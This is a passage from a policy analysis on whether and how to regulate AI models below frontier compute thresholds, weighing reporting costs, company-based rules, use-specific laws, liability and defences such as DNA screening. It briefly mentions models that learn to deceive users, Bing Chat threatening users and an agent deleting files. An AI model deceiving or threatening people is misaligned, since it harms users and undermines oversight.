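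Wei and Heim cite a 10.1% fall in identity-theft complaints attributed to data-breach reporting, which is some indirect evidence about d × m. If AI incident reporting prevented the same share of harm, d × m would be 0.1 instead of the 0.06 assumed here, and the scheme would break even at 0.06 events a year. But data breaches are a different problem, and the number of complaints doesn't measure the money lost.

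The number of reports depends on how the law defines an incident. If the law also required reports of near misses, the 60,000 reports a year in the earlier estimate would cost developers $300 million, at $5,000 each. The break-even rate would rise to about 5 events a year, even if the agency needed no more staff. A badly drafted incident rule could therefore cost more than registering every smaller model.

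Registration looks much better if the regulator can narrow the list. In the earlier example of false alarms, filtering by specialisation and general test scores left 450 of 5,000 models and found 80% as many dangerous ones as without the filter. If filtering reduced d from 0.1 to 0.08 and the agency's cost to $10 million, registration would break even at about 1.2 events a year.

A very large L can justify almost any scheme. Suppose that registering 200 specialised biology models costs $20,000 each, that the agency spends $5 million, and that a serious event would cause $100 billion in losses. With d at 0.1 and m at 0.2, the scheme would break even if there were one such event every 220 years. If m were only 0.02, because an outbreak is hard to contain, it would take one every 22 years. If a government registers any smaller models, this is a good reason to start with biology. But the same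 arithmetic would support a register for any imagined disaster, so the government also needs evidence that the models could help cause one.

### What reporting costs a developer

The most relevant official estimate comes from a proposed rule that never took effect. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed collecting the reports that President Biden's executive order required (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to notify BIS every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions on topics such as security and safety test results, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Because the duty began with training, it would have covered unreleased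 models. BIS had not issued a final rule when the order lapsed.

BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on this. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about $50,000 a year at an assumed $150 an hour.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, replied that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no number of its own (CCIA, 2024). It asked that companies report once or twice a year and have 60 days to answer questions, and it warned that BIS would also struggle to review so much information every quarter. If the true figure were ten times the official one, each company would spend $500,000, which is still half of what the hypothetical frontier scheme allows.

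Testing costs more than reporting. The Future Society, a think tank that favours regulation, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) what a model developer would spend to comply with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which it considered the strictest version then under discussion. The estimate assumed that the company would assign five extra people to internal testing for at least three months, pay for outside evaluations, and spend €360,000 on documents and a quality management system (procedures for checking its own work).

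By these figures, compliance would cost about €820,000 to €1.4 million per model. The Future Society called this negligible because it was at most 1.34% of the total investment, but that total included buying chips and other hardware and a year's pay for a large staff. The last column below instead compares the compliance cost with Heim and Koessler's estimate for renting the chips.

| Training compute | Compliance cost | Share of total investment | Share of chip rental alone |
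|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.4 million | 0.07% | 2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €980,000 | 0.42% | 14% |
| 10^24 FLOP | €820,000 | 1.34% | About 120% |

The last column treats a euro as a dollar and leaves out staff, so it overstates the burden on most companies. But The Future Society's total is probably too high for a smaller model. The organization put the investment behind a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at €61 million, because cloud providers then often had too few chips to rent out for such a run. DeepSeek later put the direct cost of V3 at less than $6 million, although V3 took more than three times as much compute.

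Under either comparison, compliance costs fall much more slowly than training costs as models get smaller. Training a model at 10^24 FLOP takes a hundredth of the compute needed at 10^26, but by The Future Society's figures, testing and documenting it would cost more than half as much. Lowering the threshold while keeping the same duties would therefore put a far heavier relative burden on smaller developers.

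### Disputes over compliance costs in Europe

Official cost estimates for the EU's AI Act mostly concern high-risk AI products, such as recruitment software, rather than the models inside them. Even so, they show that estimates depend heavily on what the analyst counts. An EU study of the original proposal, summarised by DataGuidance, estimated a cost of about €30,000 a year for an average product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years.

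Part of the disagreement was over quality management systems, which the European Commission estimated would cost about €330,000 to set up. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the €31 billion figure included this cost. Commission staff considered this misleading because, they said, most companies making AI systems already had such a system.

A cost estimate should include only what a rule adds, so the Commission's approach is right for a company that already has the system but wrong for a start-up that doesn't. The added cost of rules for frontier models also depends on what a developer already does. In Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), a summary of California's Senate Bill 53 for legislators, supporters call the bill's requirements minimal compared with what large companies already do voluntarily. A small developer that has never written a risk assessment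 would have to start from scratch.

Developers also spend time finding out whether a rule applies to them. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews with companies, found that the companies struggled most with overlapping EU laws, and that small and medium-sized firms often had trouble telling which rules applied to a particular use. The formula leaves out this work if N counts only the models a rule covers. If 100,000 people who publish models each spent $200 checking whether they had to register, the total would be $20 million.

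In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simpler technical documentation for more small and mid-sized companies, which it expected to save them at least €225 million a year, Eunews (2025) reports. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates for the wider package of reforms as simplistic and one-sided. A saving for developers is not a net benefit if the missing documents would have helped someone prevent harm.

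### What monitoring costs an agency

California estimated that a small reporting office in its Department of Justice would cost $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, under a July 2025 version of Senate Bill 53 (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025). The money would have paid for eight staff and some consultants to receive incident reports, investigate, publish summaries and enforce the law. The final act moved incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services, but the legislature's last analysis repeated the old estimate, so the figures may not match what the state now spends.

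An agency costs more if it has power over development. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to register frontier AI companies, certify their safety plans and sometimes delay new models. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies through fees. New York will also charge large developers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Fees change who pays but do not reduce the total cost, so an analyst should not count them both as a developer's cost and as part of A.

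The EU's AI Office lies somewhere between these two. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. California's estimate comes to about $250,000 a year per post, including the consultants. At that rate, 40 people would cost $10 million a year, the same as the agency in the invented frontier scheme. The $50 million in the registration scheme would pay for 200 people, or one for every 25 models.

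The AI Office also pays contractors to develop tests. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is worth €1.8 million and the lot on cyberattacks is worth €2 million, according to the LessWrong post *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding*. The research group that won the weapons lot will supply descriptions of how an attack might happen, benchmarks, and assessments of frontier models, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

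Much of this is a one-time cost, because a regulator can use a finished benchmark on many models. Running a test can be cheap by comparison (AISI's simulated network attack cost about $1 to $85 per attempt), so the main continuing cost is probably skilled staff.

With these figures, frontier monitoring could cost far more or far less than the invented $20 million. If ten developers each spent $50,000 on reports and the agency spent $2 million, the total would be $2.5 million, and the scheme would break even at one event every 80 years. If each developer spent $1.5 million and the agency spent $30 million, the total would be $45 million, and the scheme would break even at one event every four or five years. Both calculations keep the original d and m, which favors the cheaper version, since a few short reports would probably reveal less than thorough tests. There is no comparable official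 estimate for registering thousands of smaller models.

### The industry's $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the source of the largest figure in the American debate, estimates how much the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state laws on AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind and does not measure the cost of complying with any particular one. State legislatures passed 131 AI laws in 2025, and only a few of them deal with frontier models.

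The smaller of the estimate's two parts, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that overriding state laws would increase its use by 20%. Multiplying these gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services over ten years.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, and multiplies the added output each year by 17.3%, the usual federal share. It then credits the whole gain to overriding state laws, which assumes that AI would add nothing to output for ten years if those laws remained in force.

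The two parts are inconsistent. If overriding state laws increased the use of AI by 20%, as the first part assumes, a more consistent estimate of the extra tax revenue would be 20% of $561 billion, or about $112 billion. The total would then be about $151 billion, a quarter of the published figure. CCIA offers no measurement to support the 20% assumption.

Another CCIA estimate also shows how much the assumptions matter. Six months before, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) estimated a gain of up to $269 billion using a similar method but different economic forecasts.

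The underlying concern is reasonable, since a company that must follow 50 different laws may sell fewer products or delay them. But a duty to report serious incidents doesn't require a developer to change its product for each state, so a legislator considering such a duty can't use the $600 billion, or any fraction of it, as the value of c or A.

### What a report can achieve after an open-weight release

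The hypothetical schemes assume that discovering a serious problem lets people avert 40% of the resulting harm if it is in a frontier model, but only 20% if it is in a smaller one. One reason for the difference is that many smaller models are open-weight. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so reporting a problem can help only by prompting changes outside the model itself.

Suppose criminals use a model to exploit a flaw in widely used software, and the harm would be spread evenly over ten weeks if nobody intervened. If the model is closed, its developer could avert up to 80% of the harm by blocking the criminals after two weeks. The developer would avert less if the criminals switched to another model.

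With an open-weight model, the criminals can keep using their copy, so the software's maintainers have to repair the flaw. If they publish a repair after two weeks and half of their users install it immediately, m is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the maintainers receive the report late and publish the repair after seven weeks, m falls to 15%. A quick warning to the right people can therefore be more useful than a full investigation of the model.

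Other defenders can use a warning. A bank could add a check on large payments after hearing about a new kind of voice scam, and companies could stop using a fine-tuned model that deletes files. A hosting site could remove a harmful image generator, which would at least make it harder for new users to find. Biological threats have fewer quick remedies, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software.

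A report about one open-weight model can also help a government write rules for later ones. If several reports traced serious harm to models trained on the same kind of data, a legislator would have a reason to require tests before anyone released another such model. That requirement wouldn't undo the harm already reported, so it adds nothing to m for those events, but it may still be the most valuable result of the reports.

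### Costs that the formula leaves out

**Small firms and research.** Reporting rules cost the public more than the paperwork itself if they lead a start-up to abandon a useful model. The proposed US rule mostly avoided this problem because small firms could not afford to reach its thresholds. BIS could therefore certify that the rule would have no significant effect on small entities, which exempted it from the fuller analysis that US law generally requires. A federal agency that wanted reports on thousands of smaller models would probably have to do that analysis.

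Open-source projects would have particular trouble complying. BIS intended to ask who owned and possessed a model's trained parameters, but the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* points out that a project with informal contributors in several countries may have no clear owner. Some contributors might leave rather than take legal responsibility for the whole project. At $20,000 in staff time per registration, a university group that trained 50 versions of a model would spend $1 million.

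A government can reduce these costs by registering developers instead of models. If 5,000 models came from 1,000 developers, and each developer filed one $20,000 report a year, the break-even rate would fall from 7.5 to 3.5 events. If developers instead filled out a form for each model that took ten hours, at $150 an hour, the rate would fall to about 2.9. The agency would bear most of the remaining cost.

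**Attention to the largest models.** Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls rules that cover too many models a "compliance tax" and argues that they make oversight of the most dangerous models less targeted. If an agency with a fixed budget moved staff to smaller models, and the share of serious frontier events it caught in time fell from 50% to 40%, each event would cost the public another $40 million on average (0.1 × 0.4 × $1 billion). At one event every two years, that is $20 million a year, more than three times the cost of the incident-reporting scheme. New duties for smaller models therefore need their own staff.

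**Leaks.** BIS planned to ask companies how they protected their models against theft, information that a thief would want. It promised to keep the answers confidential, but companies would have sent their quarterly notifications by email. CCIA asked for a more secure method and for BIS to collect as little as possible. If a frontier register had a 1% chance each year of a leak that caused $500 million in damage, leaks would add $5 million to its expected yearly cost. A register of small models would hold fewer trade secrets, but a list of the open-weight models that officials considered most dangerous could help criminals choose one.

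Registration could falsely reassure customers, who may assume that a registered model is safe even if nobody has tested it. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, as quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, warns that people may also interpret the results of tests before release as "safety assurances". If a hospital checks a product less carefully because the model it uses is on a government list, registration could increase the harm. The agency could reduce this risk by calling the list a record of contacts and barring developers from advertising their registration.

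### The value of information

The formula also omits some benefits. A developer that must report serious incidents may take more care to prevent them, and reports may help victims find out what happened. The most important benefit it omits is probably the value of information, meaning how much the government's knowledge from monitoring improves a later decision.

BIS wanted to collect much of its information for this purpose. It planned to use the answers to decide, for example, which models were reliable enough for military products and whether the government needed to invest in defences against dangerous abilities. Even the Center for Data Innovation, which considers compute a poor measure of risk, accepted that such data would help the government understand the industry's strengths and weaknesses.

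Suppose, using invented figures, that a government is considering the registration scheme for 5,000 smaller models. The scheme would cost $150 million a year and avert $20 million of harm per serious event. Officials think there is a 20% chance that smaller models cause 15 serious events a year and an 80% chance that they cause one.

| True rate | Probability | Harm averted by registration | Net benefit of registration |
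|---|---|---|---|
| 15 events a year | 20% | $300 million | $150 million |
| 1 event a year | 80% | $20 million | −$130 million |

If the government had to decide immediately, it would reject registration, because the expected result is a loss of $74 million a year (0.2 × $150 million − 0.8 × $130 million). If it could learn the true rate first, it would introduce registration only in the bad case, for an expected gain of $30 million a year (0.2 × $150 million). Incident reporting costs $6 million a year in the earlier scheme, so if it revealed the true rate, it would be worth its cost even if no individual report prevented any harm.

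Real reports are less reliable. Suppose they correctly indicate a high rate 60% of the time when it is high, and wrongly indicate one 10% of the time when it is low. The expected gain falls to $7.6 million (0.2 × 0.6 × $150 million − 0.8 × 0.1 × $130 million), slightly more than the reports cost. If they wrongly indicate a high rate 15% of the time, the gain is only $2.4 million, which is less than the reports cost, so they would also have to prevent some harm directly to be worthwhile.

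Officials can get better information without making companies fill in longer forms. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS recommended letting companies' staff and outsiders report voluntarily. Their reports could help officials check whether a low number of company reports meant that little was going wrong.

Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on the results, and it is less useful if the response is slow. An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed both that power and the coverage of models below the compute threshold in response to opponents' concerns. If incident reports now indicated serious harm from smaller models, the legislature would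 have to pass a new law to impose any duty on their developers.

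## Which other rules could cover smaller models?

Legislators can cover smaller models without lowering the compute threshold by writing rules for large AI companies, for particular uses of AI, or for anyone whose model causes harm. Governments can also protect the people and systems that someone might attack, which works no matter who built the model.

### What a threshold is for

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines a threshold as a simple rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Some thresholds spare small organisations. US labour law, for example, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping duties. Others help officials decide where to look. The Federal Reserve, for instance, supervises US banks more strictly once their assets reach $250 billion.

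The report advises policymakers to choose criteria based on the law's purpose. Revenue or staff numbers suit a law meant to spare start-ups, while tests for dangerous skills suit a law against misuse. If the concern is disruption across society, the number of users and the kinds of decisions people use the model to make are better measures.

A quantity that fits the purpose can still be impractical. If a company learns only after release that a law covers its model, it can no longer change how it handled the training data. Outsiders also need a way to check the figure. The report cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve little if each company decides for itself whether the rule applies.

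| Trigger | When the developer knows the answer | Can outsiders check it? | Smaller models it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Partly, through whoever runs the computers | None, by definition |
| Capability | After testing | Yes, if they can repeat the tests | Any with a listed dangerous skill |
| Company size | From its accounts and budget | Usually | Potentially all of a large company's models, and none of a small one's |
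| Number of users | After release | Sometimes, but rarely for open-weight models | Popular ones |
| Type of use | When someone designs or sells a product | Yes, by examining the product | Any that people put to that use |

The report recommends training compute only as an easy first filter. It describes test results and effects on the public as more promising for safety rules, but leaves open which tests are trustworthy enough. The developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it, and a count of users would miss every unpublished model.

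The report advises against using ordinary measures of company size to decide which developers to regulate. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may also look small by number of employees. A threshold based on staff numbers could miss all of them and cover a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI.

### Regulating companies instead of models

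A test based on AI spending avoids part of this problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, suggests covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI models last year or plans to this year, though it gives that figure only as an example. Because the test includes planned spending, it could apply before a company had released or sold anything.

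They argue that much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A company may run hundreds of small models together as one system. Or it may have a powerful agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. The two would be more dangerous together than apart, but a compute threshold might cover only the agent. Some risks have nothing to do with a model's properties, such as the risk that poor security lets a foreign government steal a new training method.

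Under this approach, a company might have to report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or using. The report would cover small and unreleased models, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as new. The duty to report also wouldn't depend on what the company's tests found, so it couldn't escape the duty by testing less.

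Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year and trains 200 models, only one of them above 10^26 FLOP. The state laws' main duties apply only to that one model. A company-based rule could require one report on all 200, which might discuss only the few with worrying abilities. This would take far less work than registering every small model, because there are only five to ten US companies at the frontier, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

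A start-up that spent $20 million and built an exact copy of one of those small models would not have to report anything. That protects start-ups from paperwork, but the rule then does not cover an equally dangerous model. The spending test also counts only work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a drug company could probably spend $1 billion on specialised protein models without meeting it.

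A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. Foreign companies are harder to deal with. A government can enforce the rule against one that has offices or customers in the country, but it may not know how much a private company abroad spends.

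Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and that they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier. A second company-based scheme might cover such models if only a manageable number of firms made them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt these would work without close cooperation between countries.

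A legislature could adopt part of the idea without a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixed version in which one large model brings a company under the law, but the duties cover all its risky activities. California and Illinois already encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. Making those reports compulsory would be a modest change, because the same companies must already report incidents involving their frontier models.

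### Anthropic's proposal and the case for revenue thresholds

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government, combines a compute threshold with tests of company size. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either yearly revenue from AI above $500 million or yearly spending on AI research and development above $1 billion. The spending test would cover a rich company that sells nothing and can therefore avoid the heavier duties under the state laws. Counting only revenue from AI would also spare the retailer.

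Anthropic would require each covered developer to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders, including small ones, and on any "substantially riskier" models it uses internally. Developers could leave out most small unpublished models, which add little risk. Anthropic would also require developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws do not, but only for models above the compute threshold. It accepts that dangerous models may need less compute in future and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense.

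Anthropic has since turned these ideas into a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report from October 2026 that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

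The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If it blocked such laws even for developers the bill didn't cover, no state could require small firms to report incidents. Anthropic has not published the draft, so outsiders can't check whether it would. Anthropic's June framework would limit any override to the specific functions that Congress chose to take over, which suggests a narrower clause.

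Some investors would base the threshold on revenue alone. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for this in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a financial interest in lighter rules for start-ups. They note that several companies often contribute to one model. If one spends $40 million on the initial training and another spends $10 million on fine-tuning, it is unclear what the second company's model cost. They estimate that the final training run for one small DeepSeek model probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it, including Meta's, may have cost close to $1 billion.

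Revenue is easier to measure, and a high-revenue company can afford lawyers. But Appenzeller and Perault warn that a low threshold, such as the $5 million proposed in Colorado, would still cover many start-ups. They prefer much higher thresholds and mention one of $100 billion proposed in Texas.

By the California report's standard, a revenue threshold works well for sparing start-ups but is a poor way to find dangerous models. An unpublished model may earn nothing, and a developer can give an open-weight model away. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would add a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer. The state laws use a revenue test only to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

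### Rules on particular uses

**The EU's ban on fake sexual imagery.** From December 2, 2026, the AI Act bans certain systems that produce sexual material, whatever the model's size. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban, which covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

A provider may not supply a system intended to make such material. It also may not supply a more general system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make the material with it without significant technical changes. The recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The safeguards must match the state of the art and either stop the system from making the material or make that sufficiently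 unlikely. A company that uses a system but doesn't supply it breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material.

The ban would apply to a copy of DeepNude no matter how little compute its developer used. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager running the app at home is probably outside the ban, though national criminal law may apply. The ban also allows developers to build the underlying ability, so it doesn't stop anyone from training such a model and keeping it private.

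The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models. It covers AI systems, and someone who uploads only a file of parameters might argue that the file is not yet a system. The recitals mention open-source release only as a factor in what corrections a provider can reasonably make after misuse. An anonymous uploader outside Europe faces little risk of enforcement, since even the AI Office's new inspection powers cover only premises in the EU.

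California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, applies to whoever operates the chatbot. The duties depend on what the chatbot does, so a company can't avoid them by using a smaller model. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* dates the law to October 13, 2025, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive state law of its kind.

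The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires an operator to say clearly that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

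Operators must report to the state every year from July 1, 2027. *New Laws 2026* says each report must describe the operator's protocols and state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. This is one of the few reporting duties in the United States that apply to small models. The referral count will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at detecting it, and the count doesn't show whether anyone got help.

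A protocol can't guarantee a good response, and it does little for a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot over months. The act also can't help someone who runs an open-weight companion at home, because there is no operator. A foreign company that serves Californians may ignore the act.

Both laws name a specific harm, but broader rules on use can cover a lot of harmless activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue this using a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They say that, read literally, the bill could have required a business to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on use are also a poor defence against a model that learns during training to deceive people, since users usually can't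 detect this.

### Liability after harm

People harmed because a developer failed to take reasonable care may be able to sue for compensation. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that this duty already exists in US common law, so it doesn't depend on a new AI statute. The duty has no compute threshold, and it can apply to an unreleased model that harms someone outside the company. Anthropic would preserve these claims and would not let a company use compliance with a federal AI law as a defense against them.

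A statute can make such claims easier. Anyone harmed by a violation of California's chatbot law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A victim can therefore sue even without being able to put a dollar figure on the harm. The law has no civil penalties, so enforcement relies heavily on these lawsuits.

The threat of a lawsuit is weaker for a small developer. Suppose a model causes $50 million in harm, and the victims have a 20% chance of identifying the developer and winning in court. A large company would expect to pay $10 million (0.2 × $50 million). A firm with only $2 million in assets would expect to pay at most $400,000, so it has much less reason to spend on precautions. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap for known firms, but an anonymous uploader wouldn't buy it.

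Victims may still be able to sue someone else. In the earlier example of the deleted payroll records, the payroll company knows who sold it the agent, even if nobody can find the person who fine-tuned the model. But if every likely defendant is abroad, a court may award damages that the victims can never collect.

### Protecting the targets

Some defences work even if nobody learns who built a model. Anthropic devotes half of its framework to them, mostly for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic is an AI developer, so it benefits if the public pays for part of the defence against risks its industry creates. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also support large investments in such defences if dangerous abilities spread, and many of the measures would also help against ordinary crime and natural disease.

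Someone who designs a virus on a computer has to obtain its genetic material, for example from a company that makes DNA to order. Anthropic would require these companies to check every order for known or predicted hazards and to verify customers who want worrying sequences. Makers of benchtop DNA machines would have the same duty. These checks are equally useful whether the design came from a large model, a small one or a textbook.

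Screening has gaps. The software might not recognise a new sequence designed by a specialised model, and a customer could order from a country that doesn't require screening. Screening also doesn't stop someone who already has a sample of a dangerous virus.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic proposes funding public agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now, with a turnaround of less than seven days. It also proposes binding schedules for installing fixes in critical infrastructure.

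The installation schedules may matter more than the faster turnaround. In the earlier example, a software flaw would cause harm evenly over ten weeks, and a repair published after two weeks and installed by half of users would avert 40% of that harm. Publishing the repair a week sooner would raise this to 45% (0.9 × 0.5). If the repair came out on the original date but 80% of users installed it, it would avert 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

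Small hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to do this, so Anthropic proposes sending them engineers. Old equipment that can't receive updates has to be isolated or replaced, which will take years.

Fraud has similar remedies. Banks can confirm unusual payments through a second channel, and companies can adopt login methods that a fake email can't defeat. No comparable protection exists against fake sexual imagery, because an offender needs only an ordinary photograph of the victim.

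### The best rule for each model and harm

The first table uses the four groups of models introduced at the start. A "large AI company" here is one that meets a spending test such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

| Group | Made by a large AI company | Made by anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, published | Existing frontier laws | Existing frontier laws, with fines added for failing to report incidents |
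| Above the threshold, unpublished | Company-based reports that include internal use | Compulsory incident reports, also with fines |
| Below the threshold, published | Company-based reports | Rules on use, incident reports and liability |
| Below the threshold, unpublished | Company-based reports on unusually risky models | Incident reports and liability, plus a capability trigger for specialised biology models |

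The second table matches rules to harms and considers developers that a government can't identify or reach.

| Harm | Best rule | If the developer is unknown or abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual imagery | A ban on the systems and on their use | Hosting sites can remove copies, but private ones remain |
| Harm from companion chatbots | Duties on the operator, backed by lawsuits | Very little works |
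| Fraud and disinformation | Payment checks and secure logins | They still work against fraud, but not against disinformation |
| Software flaws and cyberattacks | Faster repairs that more users install | It still works |
| Help with biological weapons | DNA screening, plus reports on specialised models | Screening still works where suppliers must do it |
| Misaligned behaviour | Company-based reports and incident reports | Only the model's users or victims can report it |

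None of these rules would stop someone from fine-tuning an open-weight image generator at home and making sexual images of people he knows. Criminal law may apply, but only once somebody finds out. A small foreign laboratory could also train a dangerous biology model without telling anyone. The first warning might come when a DNA supplier flagged an order, or from an outbreak if the sequence was new enough to pass the screening.

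## When is a problem worth regulating now?

Governments usually have to decide whether to regulate smaller models before they know how much harm these models will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

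The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report on how California should carry out Senate Bill 53, describes the same dilemma and adds that ineffective early rules can become entrenched. It presents the act as a partial solution because developers' disclosures will give officials evidence for later rules. But nearly all the reports the act requires are about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so officials will learn little from them about smaller models.

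The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life. By the time people discover the bad ones, he wrote, the technology is often so much a part of the economy that "its control is extremely difficult" (quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects appear late because an early technology is still changing, and many of them become visible only after people have built it into products and used it widely.

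Collingridge had in mind a gradual loss of control, but the developer of an open-weight model loses most of its control over the model on the day of release, before anyone has seen how people use it.

### The option value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar choice in environmental policy. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines whether to develop a natural area when the development is irreversible and its future costs are uncertain.

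Suppose a dam would earn $100 million but destroy a valley. Officials think the valley is equally likely to be worth $150 million or $30 million, which averages $90 million, so building the dam looks slightly better. If they could learn the valley's true value by waiting a year, they would keep the valley if it was worth $150 million and build the dam if it was worth $30 million. The expected value would be $125 million (0.5 × $150 million + 0.5 × $100 million). Waiting is therefore worth $25 million more than building immediately, minus the cost of the delay.

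The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It can be a reason to delay regulation, since companies can't recover what they spend on complying with a rule. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how quasi-option value relates to a similar argument for delaying investments.

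The same reasoning can favour early regulation, because the release of an open-weight model is also irreversible. A government can lift a delay later, but it can't recall copies of a released model. The OECD notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible, so officials have to compare the two.

Waiting is also valuable only if officials learn something. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whatever anyone decided about the land. Information about AI often doesn't arrive by itself, so a government that merely waits may know little more a year later. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

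### A rule for acting now

Let p be the chance that a problem is serious, and H the irreversible harm that people would suffer while the government waited to find out. Let K be the money lost on a rule that turned out to be needless. Waiting has an expected loss of p × H, and acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p) × K. The government should therefore act now if:

p × H > (1 − p) × K

Rearranging this gives:

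p > K / (K + H)

If K is $150 million and H is $1 billion, the threshold is 150 / 1,150, or about 13%. Officials would only need to think the chance of a serious problem was higher than that, even if they thought a serious problem was unlikely.

The rule assumes the government would otherwise adopt the same measure later, so K counts as a loss only if the problem turns out to be minor. The rule also assumes the measure would prevent all of H. The table shows how the line moves when these assumptions change.

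| Change | K | H | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
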